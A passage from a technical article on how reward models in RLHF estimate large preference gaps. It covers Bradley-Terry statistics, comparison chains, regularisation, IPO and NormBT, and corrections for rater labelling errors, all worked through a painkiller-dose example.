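If this bias carries over to reward models, a small dataset of close comparisons would tend to make the estimated reward gaps too large. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, may counteract this. The analogy is limited because an experimenter sets a tone's strength in decibels, whereas a reward model must also learn what makes one response better than another.

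### Reaching a large gap in steps

Moderately clear comparisons can also measure a large gap directly, without any assumption about features, if there are responses of intermediate quality. A developer might place two answers between the correct painkiller answer and the dangerous one, the first leaving out an important warning and the second giving a slightly excessive limit. If each answer is 2 log-odds units better than the next, raters prefer the better answer in each neighboring pair 88% of the time. The developer then adds the three estimated gaps to get the full one.

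Suppose the developer has $n$ labels in total and splits a gap of $d$ into $k$ equal steps. Each step gets $n/k$ labels, and the variances of the separate estimates add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d) \approx \frac{k^2}{n}\left(e^{d/k}+2+e^{-d/k}\right)$$

The table gives this variance multiplied by $n$, so smaller numbers are better.

| Steps | Gap of 6 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405.4 | 22,028 |
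| 2 | 88.5 | 602 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 271 |
| 4 | 107.3 | 228 |
| 5 | 140.5 | 238 |

Measuring the gap of 6 to within half a unit takes 1,622 labels in one step and 343 in three. Measuring the gap of 10 to the same precision takes about 88,000 labels in one step and 913 in four. Very short steps waste labels because each adds its own error while covering little distance.

The best length for a step is again about 2.4. The variance equals $d^2$ divided by the product of $n$ and the information about $\log s$ at a gap of $d/k$, so it is smallest when the steps have the length that gives the most information about the scale. At that length the variance is about $2.28\,d^2/n$, which grows with the square of the gap instead of exponentially.

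An intermediate response helps much only if it lies well inside the gap. The clumsy answer doesn't, because it is still 5.5 away from the dangerous one. Splitting the labels equally between the clumsy answer's comparisons with the correct and dangerous answers gives a variance of $502/n$, which is worse than comparing the correct and dangerous answers directly. The best split lowers this only to $316/n$.

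Real comparisons form networks rather than single chains, and statisticians analyse them as electrical circuits. Each response is a junction, and each compared pair is a resistor whose resistance is the variance of that gap when estimated from its own labels alone. The variance of any gap in the network is approximately the effective resistance between the two responses. Resistances add along a chain, and parallel routes lower the total. If a developer spends half the labels on the direct comparison and half on the three-step chain, the variance for the gap of 6 is about $142/n$, which is higher than if every label went to the chain. Dividing the labels among ten different three-step chains keeps the same precision and makes the result less dependent on any one intermediate answer.

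*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that when every connected pair has many labels, the relative error in estimated quality scales with the square root of the comparison network's resistance, and that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) proves a similar bound for maximum likelihood, the method behind the usual reward-model loss. This bound depends on the largest quality gap between responses that raters compare directly, not on the largest gap in the whole collection. The paper also shows that in some networks where raters compare only neighbouring items, distant items are nearly as easy to compare as close ones, provided the neighbourhoods are large enough.

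In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) extend this kind of guarantee to much less regular networks. Their error bound has one term for the resistance between the two items and another for how well connected the whole network is. Under a further condition, the estimated gaps follow a normal distribution, which justifies ordinary error bars. But they assume the range of rewards stays bounded as the number of items grows, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of very large direct gaps.

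The chain also makes infinite estimates less likely. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other group. If all 60 labels compare the correct answer directly with the dangerous one, the chance that at least one rater picks the dangerous answer is about 14%. If the labels are split evenly across three steps, each with a reward gap of 2, the chance that the lower-reward answer wins at least once on every step is about 78%.

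### Unanimous judges in classical scaling

Thurstone's original method converted the share of judges who preferred one specimen into a distance, then averaged distances over many comparisons. A unanimous share converts to an infinite distance, which ruins the average. Thurstone knew that very lopsided shares gave unreliable distances. He noted that shares of 0.99 and 0.55 deserved different weights, and proposed weighting each distance by the inverse of its squared standard error. With equal numbers of judges and equal variation in their impressions, that weight is proportional to $\varphi(z)^2/[p(1-p)]$, the Fisher information derived earlier for the Thurstone model. A share of 0.55 gets about nine times the weight of 0.99. As the share approaches 100%, the weight shrinks faster than the distance grows, so a unanimous comparison adds nothing to the weighted average.

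Many practitioners left out extreme shares, and J. P. Guilford's 1954 textbook advised against using any above 0.977 or below 0.023. Omitting them left gaps in the table of distances. *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data* (Gulliksen, 1955) gave a procedure for fitting a scale despite the gaps. The fitted scale connected distant items through the remaining comparisons, so researchers could study widely separated items even if many comparisons were unanimous.

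Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, object that omitting unanimous pairs discards the information that one option is strongly preferred. Omitting them can also introduce a bias. Suppose many pairs have a true gap of 4 and each gets 20 labels. About 70% of them will be unanimous and so be omitted. Most of the rest will have a single dissenting vote, which implies a gap of about 2.9. An analyst who relied on the direct estimates from the remaining pairs would underestimate the gap, because the omitted pairs were the ones on which raters agreed most.

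Adjusting the counts by half a vote keeps a unanimous pair in the data but makes its estimated gap depend on the number of voters. Tsukida and Gupta prefer to fit all the comparisons together by maximum likelihood. A unanimous pair can then widen the estimated gap between its two items, while comparisons with other items keep the estimates finite. The estimates stay finite only if the upsets connect the network as Ford's theorem requires. Otherwise the analyst needs an outside assumption, such as a prior distribution for the rewards.

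### What can go wrong with a chain

Adding up steps assumes that the same curve describes both small and large gaps. If raters agree 88.1% of the time on each of three steps, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that one rater in 404 will prefer the dangerous answer in a direct comparison. The Thurstone model predicts about one in 5,000, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of 8.5 instead of 6. The developer may not be able to tell which prediction is right, even with very precise labels on the intermediate steps.

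The steps may also fail to add up because raters are less consistent about some responses than others. This happens in Thurstone's handwriting example, where raters agree equally often about differences of unequal size. A later experiment provides a way to test for the problem. For *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone asked 250 high-school students in Chicago which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs of thirteen groups. He placed the groups on one scale and used it to predict the share of students choosing each group in every pair. The predictions missed by an average of 3.55 percentage points when he assumed that the students' impressions varied equally for every group, and by 2.49 points when he let the variation differ.

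Those errors are fairly small near an even split, where 3.55 percentage points correspond to about 0.14 in log-odds. Near 99.75% agreement, only a quarter of a point is left before agreement is unanimous. A scale can therefore pass this test on average and still be badly wrong about the largest gaps.

Systematic errors can accumulate too. If raters exaggerate every step by 0.3, a three-step chain overstates the total by 0.9, and collecting more labels will not fix the error. Thurstone suspected that judges exaggerate the contrast between two specimens most when nothing else distinguishes them. A developer who builds intermediate answers by changing one sentence at a time could create such pairs, although Thurstone expected the effect to be slight for small differences.

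A chain also needs intermediate responses, but many datasets contain only two responses per prompt. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT provide more, but the pairs taken from one rater's ranking are always consistent with each other and so contain no upsets. A chain therefore needs rankings from several raters.

### No chain from one prompt to another

Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons in a dataset with 50,000 prompts form at least 50,000 separate networks. No chain of comparisons connects the painkiller answers to answers about baking bread. If each response's reward were a separate unknown, labels on bread recipes could not improve the estimate of the reward gap between any two painkiller answers.

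In a real reward model, shared features supply the connection. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the directions of the weights that change reward differences. A feature such as "this prompt concerns medicine" cancels out because it has the same value for both responses, whereas accuracy can differ between them. If accuracy has the same weight in every subject, moderately clear comparisons between bread recipes also measure how bad a dangerous medical error is.

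Suppose the accuracy weight is 5.5 and 1,000 labels compare recipes whose accuracy differs by 0.44 units, so that raters agree about 92% of the time. The labels then estimate that weight with a standard error of 0.26. A thousand labels on pairs like clumsy against dangerous, where accuracy differs by a full unit, would give a standard error of 0.50. If recipes and medical answers share the same accuracy weight, the recipe labels are the better way to estimate the medical gap.

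Suppose that accuracy has a weight of 5.5 in recipes but 9 in medicine, and the reward model has only one accuracy feature for both. Fitting that feature's weight to 1,000 typical labels of each kind gives about 5.7. The medical labels hardly raise it, because a gap of 5.7 already predicts only about three upsets per thousand, and a gap of 9 predicts almost none. A larger weight would also fit the recipe labels worse. The reward model would rank the medical answers correctly but understate the gap between them by more than three units. A separate feature for medical accuracy would avoid this error, but then only medical comparisons could determine its weight.

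Developers could instead ask raters to compare responses to different prompts, and doing so would also affect which pairs are worth labelling. *Reviving The Classics* points out that such comparisons require a single reward function that applies across prompts and guides raters' choices. This assumption is easy to accept when two prompts differ by one word and mean the same thing, but harder to accept when raters compare a painkiller answer with a bread recipe, because they may have no common standard for judging which is better.

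## What training does with pairs that everyone judges the same way

Fisher information limits how precisely any method can estimate a gap from a given set of labels. The gap a reward model learns also depends on the training settings, which largely determine the gap's size when all the labels on a pair agree.

Suppose a rater has chosen the correct painkiller answer over the dangerous one, and the reward model is trained on this label repeatedly. Each time, the label pushes up the gap between the two answers' scores, and the size of the push equals the probability that the model still gives to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6, so the push shrinks as the gap grows but always acts to widen it.

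If each update raises the gap by $\eta$ times the push, and $\eta$ is small, reaching a gap of $d$ from zero takes about $(e^d+d-1)/\eta$ updates. With $\eta=0.1$, it takes about 84 updates to reach a gap of 2, 576 to reach 4 and 4,084 to reach 6. The gap grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, with no upper limit.

### When the best-fitting gap is infinite

When every label for a pair favors the same response, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, however few labels there are. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of five straight wins. An infinite gap would rule out a loss in the sixth game, which five wins hardly justify. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the same happens when a prompt has only one comparison, as is common in datasets.

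A reward model uses the same parameters to score every pair, so all the gaps can grow without limit only if some setting of those parameters ranks every training pair as labelled. Statisticians call this condition separation. A model with 4,096 features can achieve it for any labels on 4,096 comparisons, as long as no comparison's feature difference is a linear combination of the others. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that, barring similar dependencies, the model has an even chance of separating 8,192 comparisons labelled by coin flip. Developers usually train the whole language model along with the score layer, which makes separation even easier.

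Some fitted gaps can become infinite even when raters disagree on other pairs. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this quasi-complete separation. It can happen in the two-feature example, where the true weights are 0.5 for clarity and 5.5 for accuracy. A hundred raters compare the correct answer with the clumsy one, and 62 choose the correct one. Another hundred compare the clumsy answer with the dangerous one, and all of them choose the clumsy one, which happens about two times in three when the true gap is 5.5. Both weights start at zero, and each update applies the average push from each pair's labels with $\eta = 0.1$.

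| Updates | Correct against clumsy (true gap 0.5) | Clumsy against dangerous (true gap 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.49 | 9.2 |

The first gap settles because the 38 dissenting labels counteract its growth. The second passes its true value after about 2,500 updates and keeps growing. It is 0.9 too low after 1,000 updates and 3.7 too high after 100,000. The ranking is correct from the first update onward. If a single rater had chosen the dangerous answer, the second gap would have settled at 4.6.

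If each pair had only one label, and both labels favoured the better answer, the reward gap between the answers would grow at the same rate in both pairs. The reward model would then penalise a clumsy paragraph as much as a dangerous dose, however long training lasted.

Developers often train reward models only briefly. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a single pass over 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, which is about 313 updates. Short training tends to leave the reward gap too small on pairs that should have a large one, but a high learning rate can offset this.

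Labels on related pairs can also stop the gap from growing, sometimes too early. In the earlier example, labels on bread recipes kept a medical gap at 5.7 instead of 9.

### How a prior determines the estimate

Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The weights stop growing when this shrinkage offsets the increase from the labels. Ridge regularisation is similar and adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the estimates. Glickman notes that this is equivalent to assuming a normal prior centred at zero and choosing the most probable values.

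Suppose 20 raters unanimously prefer the correct answer to the dangerous one. The labels alone imply only that the gap is probably above 1.8. An analyst adds a normal prior on the gap, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. With $n$ unanimous labels, the most probable gap maximises

$$n\log\sigma(d) - \frac{d^2}{2s^2}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$d\,(1+e^d) = n s^2$$

The table gives the solutions. Its last column applies the same priors to a pair on which the raters split 13 to 7.

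| Prior standard deviation | 20 unanimous labels | 200 unanimous labels | 13 of 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 0.62 |

Once the prior's standard deviation reaches 2, raising it further barely changes the estimate for the split vote, but each doubling adds about 1.1 to the estimate for the unanimous vote. Because $n$ and $s^2$ enter the equation only as a product, doubling the standard deviation has the same effect as collecting four times as many unanimous labels. The estimated gap alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a wider prior or more labels produced it.

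The shape of the prior also matters. The half-vote correction described earlier is a prior, and Glickman suggests choosing the fraction of a vote by deciding how likely a player should be to win the next game after a single win. Adding half a vote to each side makes that chance 75%. An analyst who thinks it should be 99% would add 1/98 of a vote to each side, and 20 unanimous labels would then give a gap of 7.6 instead of 3.7.

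For small gaps, the half-vote correction is almost identical to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2. For large gaps, its penalty grows roughly in proportion to the gap, whereas the normal prior's penalty grows with the square. With 200 unanimous labels, the estimated gap is 6.0 under the half-vote correction and 5.1 under the normal prior. Checking that the two agree on close pairs therefore doesn't help an analyst choose between them for lopsided ones.

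Developers can choose the strength of a penalty by testing predictions on labels held back from training. Glickman warns that highly separated datasets may not contain enough information to choose it this way. Held-back labels on a lopsided pair nearly all agree too, so if the true gap is 6, a reward model that puts it at 9 has an average loss per label only 0.005 higher than one that gets it right.

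In a reward model with fixed features, the penalty applies to the weights, and the gap between two responses is the product of the weights and the feature differences. The prior on the gap is therefore wider when the responses' features differ more. Suppose two unrelated pairs have 20 unanimous labels each, and the second pair's feature difference is twice as long as the first's. If the prior standard deviation is 2 for the first gap, it is 4 for the second. The estimated gaps are then 3.2 and 4.3, even though raters agreed equally about both pairs.

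### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined training that treats a unanimous preference as certain. The reward gap between the two responses is then infinite, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer restrains the policy. Yet labels can be unanimous by chance. When 80% of raters prefer a response, three labels all favour it about half the time.

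"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also observes that reward models trained on unanimous labels underfit in practice, because developers regularise them, which keeps the rewards finite. The paper suggests that this makes standard RLHF more robust than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In an example with three possible responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength tested.

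Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the policy's log-odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one, compared with the reference model. For each label, the loss is proportional to

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The loss is the same whether $h$ overshoots the target or falls short by the same amount, so training on a unanimous pair lowers $h$ once it exceeds $1/(2\tau)$. In the same three-response test, IPO kept the policy close to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

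This keeps $h$ finite but doesn't measure the size of the preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the best-fitting policy has the same margin over the reference model for every labelled pair. If a pair has many labels and a share $p$ of them favour one response, minimising the average loss for that pair alone gives $h = (p-0.5)/\tau$. This is $0.122/\tau$ for correct against clumsy and $0.498/\tau$ for correct against dangerous. The second value is about 4 times the first, although its log-odds gap is 12 times as large. Increasing that gap to 9 would raise $h$ by only half a percent.

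Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues deliberately chose a bounded target. On the log-odds scale, going from 99.75% agreement to 99.9% counts for as much as going from 50% to 71%, and they suggest this may be undesirable. But a developer who needs to distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 9 cannot do so with IPO.

### Errors that spread to closer pairs

An error in a large gap can also spoil predictions about pairs that raters never compared. Suppose a dataset compares the correct and clumsy answers only with the dangerous one, with reward gaps of 6 and 5.5. Subtracting gives a gap of 0.5 between the correct and clumsy answers, so the reward model predicts that 62% of raters would prefer the correct one. If training underestimates the share of raters who prefer the correct answer to the dangerous one by 0.1 percentage points, that prediction falls to 54%, and if it overestimates the share by the same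 amount, the prediction rises to 73%.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this effect in general. In their example, 99% of choices favour $i$ over $k$ and 2% favour $k$ over $j$. Two reward models both learn the 2% correctly, but one learns 99.99% for the first pair and the other 98.01%. Their formula then gives predictions of 99.5% and 50% for $i$ against $j$. (The paper prints 96% for the first, apparently a slip.)

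The predicted probability can provably become sensitive beyond any limit to small changes in the known probabilities if the known preferences are strong enough. The proof covers any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1, so the Thurstone model has the same problem. In the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability changes more than twice as fast as one of the known probabilities over about 7% of all possible combinations, and more than ten times as fast over about 0.3%. In these cases, two strong preferences nearly cancel. If both preferences point the same way, the predicted preference is even stronger, and an error in a known probability hardly changes the predicted one.

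Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether language models behave this way by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They held one preference at 99%, varied a second in steps of five percentage points, and left the third pair out of the data. The trained model's preference on that third pair jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some large jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which they tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

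They conclude that developers must either represent strong preferences and accept less robustness, or weaken those preferences to gain it. Comparing the close answers directly would avoid this choice for those pairs, because the reward model would no longer have to subtract one poorly measured gap from another.

### Responses that look different get larger updates

In a real reward model, two pairs with the same predicted gap can get updates of very different sizes. Xie and colleagues trace this to the representation $h$, the list of numbers that the score layer converts into a reward. For that layer, the length of the gradient is exactly

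$$\|\nabla_{w}\mathcal L\| = \big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\|$$

The first factor is the predicted chance of the wrong choice, and the second is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, the derivation gives only an upper bound of the same form, which requires a smoothness assumption. Measurements support the pattern, since gradients still grew strongly with distance among pairs with nearly the same predicted gap.

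Updates are larger when the two responses are farther apart, which partly offsets the shrinking of updates on lopsided pairs. Xie and colleagues measured these distances on RewardBench, a benchmark that scores reward models by how often they rank the better of two responses higher. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were far apart. Reasoning pairs, such as a working program and a copy with one bug, were the closest. Many lopsided safety pairs therefore get relatively large updates, at least until the reward model predicts the choice confidently.

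The distance between two answers' representations doesn't always reflect how dangerous the worse answer is, though. A dangerous answer about a painkiller may differ from the correct one by a single digit, so their representations could be close and the updates small from the start.

Distance affects the gap even more than it affects the gradient. If the representations stay fixed, one update with learning rate $\eta$ widens the gap by

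$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\|^2$$

Doubling the distance makes the gap grow four times as fast.

To reduce this effect, Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by $\mu/\|h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\|$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the distances. This average keeps the typical weight near 1 as the representations change during training. With NormBT, the length of the score layer's gradient no longer scales with the distance. By the calculation above, the gap still grows faster for distant pairs, but in proportion to the distance rather than the distance squared.

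They compared the two losses using two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly.

| Language model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Safety, standard loss | Safety, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 84.2 |
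| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 89.9 | 88.8 |

Reasoning scores rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points. The average over all four RewardBench categories (reasoning, safety and two kinds of chat) rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, the reasoning gain was 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, and safety changed by −0.2 points with a standard error of 0.5.

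The results are good evidence that the standard loss undertrains subtle pairs in runs of this length. They don't show whether either loss gets the size of large gaps right, because RewardBench checks only which response scores higher. If labels were unlimited and the reward model could match the true choice frequencies, fixed positive weights on the pairs would not change the best-fitting rewards. NormBT's advantage therefore comes from limited data, limited training or an imperfect fit.

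Training can also widen the gaps between rewards by lengthening the representations. A reward is the product of the score layer's weights and the representation, so shrinking the weights alone does not limit the gaps if the representations can grow. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify excessive variation in the length of these representations as the main source of over-optimisation in reward models, which makes them generalise poorly to new inputs.

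### When raters don't follow the model

When no set of rewards can reproduce the raters' choice frequencies, training moves towards the closest available fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that this fit minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset.

This measure gives little weight to errors in large gaps. It is 0.011 per comparison when the model predicts 4 for a true gap of 6, and 0.36 when it predicts 2.5 for a true gap of 0.5. Both predictions are off by two log-odds units, but the second value is more than 30 times as large. If a reward model has to compromise between a lopsided pair and an equally common close pair, it will usually give up accuracy on the lopsided one.

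Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory with artificial choices that no set of rewards could reproduce. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the best fit that the theory predicted, but the probabilities computed from them were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average. The error was 2.8 points when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. More labels help a reward model get closer to the best fit, but they cannot remove the error in that fit.

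They also say that the Bradley-Terry model is sure to fit if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent, as if from two separate generators, one good and one bad. Developers may violate this condition when they create one response by editing the other, for example by inserting a wrong dose into a correct answer.

Two properties of the data determine how many labels a reward model needs to rank responses well. One is the margin, which is how far apart the true rewards are. The other is connectivity, which is how well the training comparisons would reveal any difference between two candidate reward functions that affects the test responses. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses from very poor to very good. Connectivity and accuracy were both low at either extreme, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

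Lopsided pairs increase the margin, but a dataset full of them can have poor connectivity. When Pukdee and colleagues multiplied all the true rewards by a large factor, the margins grew and the connectivity fell. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy in that case, but made no difference when the rewards were so close together that the small margin limited accuracy.

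They also measured both properties on real preference data. They trained a score layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, leaving the underlying Llama 3.1 8B model unchanged. They tested every reward model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labelled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
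| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety comparisons, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of the two safety datasets to this mismatch, which the connectivity figures reflect. SHP came second in accuracy, with the highest connectivity but the smallest margin.

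The margins also suggest that training can overstate gaps. Read as log-odds, the HH-RLHF margin of 10.8 implies odds of nearly 50,000 to 1, yet that reward model ranked about a quarter of the test pairs wrongly. If its gaps were accurate, roughly half the test pairs would have to be near-ties and the rest very far apart. More likely, training made the reward gaps much larger than 10,000 single labels could justify. The mismatch between its training and test data may explain some of the errors, but the reward model trained on UltraFeedback had an even larger margin and still ranked 18% of the pairs wrongly.

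## How labelling mistakes limit the largest gap that can be learned

In the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose the worse response less often as the gap in reward grows. Real raters also misread the instructions, lose concentration or click the wrong button, and they may do so just as often when one response is plainly better.

Suppose 10% of a rater's answers are random. Half of those land on the better response by luck, so 5% of all labels go against the rater's own judgement, however large the gap. This 5% is the labelling error rate, $\varepsilon$. If $p=\sigma(d)$ is the chance of choosing the better response without mistakes, the chance with them is

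$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

### The ceiling

A standard reward model has no term for mistakes, so it looks for the gap that makes $\sigma(\hat d)$ equal to $q$:

$$\hat d = \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)e^{d}+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon e^{d}+1-\varepsilon}$$

As $d$ grows, $\hat d$ approaches $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With a 5% error rate this ceiling is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9.

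| True gap | Better response chosen, no mistakes | Better response chosen, 5% mistakes | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 61.0% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The true gap between the correct and dangerous painkiller answers is 12 times the gap between the correct and clumsy ones, but the fitted gap is only 6.5 times as large. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of this wrong ratio more precise. With $\tau=1$, the policy would favour the correct answer over the dangerous one by an extra factor of 18 instead of 403, and no single change to $\tau$ can correct both gaps. Even an error rate of 1% shrinks a gap of 6 to 4.4.

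The distortion can also change rankings. In the earlier example with two features, clarity had a weight of 0.5 and accuracy 5.5. If raters compare only the correct answer with the clumsy one and the clumsy answer with the dangerous one, the fitted weights are 0.45 and 2.87. An answer eight units clearer than the correct one but one unit less accurate should score 1.5 lower, but the reward model would score it about 0.7 higher.

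Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a case in which random mistakes shrink the scale of the weights without changing their direction. This case requires feature differences spread symmetrically in every direction and unlimited labels. The painkiller pairs don't fit it, because the clarity differences all produce small gaps and the accuracy differences all produce large ones.

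The ceiling applies to a pair whose fitted gap matches its own choice frequencies. A reward model that memorises single labels can far exceed it, as in the experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, where margins were around 11. A chain of intermediate answers can also exceed it. Splitting a true gap of 6 into three steps of 2 gives three fitted gaps of 1.68, which add up to 5.0. This total is still too small, but it is much closer to 6 than the gap fitted from a direct comparison.

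### What remains after correcting for mistakes

If the developer knows $\varepsilon$, the bias is easy to remove. Subtracting the expected mistakes gives $p=(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the true gap follows from $p$. The information about that gap is again the squared slope of the choice curve divided by the variance of a label:

$$I_\varepsilon(d) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

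Without mistakes, the denominator is $p(1-p)$, which cancels one of the two $p(1-p)$ factors in the numerator, so the information falls like $e^{-d}$. If labellers make mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$, the denominator approaches $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ as the gap $d$ grows. Both factors then remain, and the information falls like $e^{-2d}$, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the number of labels needed by about 7.4 instead of 2.7.

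| Gap | Labels for a standard error of 0.5, no mistakes | Labels with 5% mistakes, rate known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 21 |
| 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 4 | 226 | 978 |
| 6 | 1,622 | about 40,000 |

At a gap of 6, each label carries about 1/25 as much information as it would without mistakes. Out of 1,000 raters, about 52 choose the dangerous answer. If the gap were infinite, 50 would still choose it by mistake. The developer has to detect those two extra votes in a count that varies by about seven from one sample to the next. With 1,622 labels, the share choosing the correct answer reaches 95% about a third of the time, and the corrected estimate is then infinite.

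The developer would also have to know the error rate almost exactly. Raters in this example choose the correct answer 94.78% of the time. If the developer assumes an error rate of 4%, the estimated gap is 4.3. If they assume 5.2%, it is 8.3, and if they assume 5.3%, no finite gap fits the raters' choices.

Labelling mistakes affect moderately clear comparisons much less. If the error rate is known to be 5%, measuring the gap of 6 to within half a unit with a three-step chain takes about 530 labels, compared with 343 without mistakes.

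### Error rates in reward models

Reward models have allowed for labelling mistakes since the early days of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. When fitting the reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because human raters have a constant probability of error that does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme.

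With this term, the loss for one label is $-\log[0.05+0.9\,\sigma(d)]$, where $d$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Suppose the model already scores the correct painkiller answer 6 above the dangerous one, and a rater picks the dangerous one. The standard loss pushes the gap down with a gradient of 0.9975, and the adjusted loss with a gradient of 0.043, because it treats the label as probably a mistake. This keeps a few mistaken labels from shrinking a large gap, but it also weakens the effect of genuine disagreement, which would show how large the gap is.

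Christiano and colleagues report that they found the adjustment helpful in early experiments. Their published tests removed other components one at a time but not this one, so the tests don't show how much it contributed. Later descriptions of reward modelling usually give the loss without it. Lambert's textbook, updated in November 2026, has sections on losses with margins, on several comparisons per prompt and on rankings, but none on an error rate.

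A more common remedy is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used it for reward models in the form

$$\mathcal L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d)$$

Smoothing shrinks the learned gaps, whereas correcting for labelling mistakes would enlarge them. If raters choose the better response with probability $q$, smoothing trains the model to predict $\alpha+(1-2\alpha)q$, which has the same effect as adding a second round of mistakes. With $\alpha=0.05$ and perfectly accurate labels, smoothing alone limits the learned gap to 2.9. If 5% of the labels are also wrong, the model learns a gap of 2.2 when the true gap is 6.

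Smoothing is a poor way to recover the size of a gap, but it guards against overconfidence and can improve rankings. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly approached zero and the model learned superficial patterns. Smoothing prevented this and improved accuracy on held-out pairs.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that does undo the mistakes on average. It subtracts the reversed label's loss where smoothing adds it:

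$$\hat{\mathcal L} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

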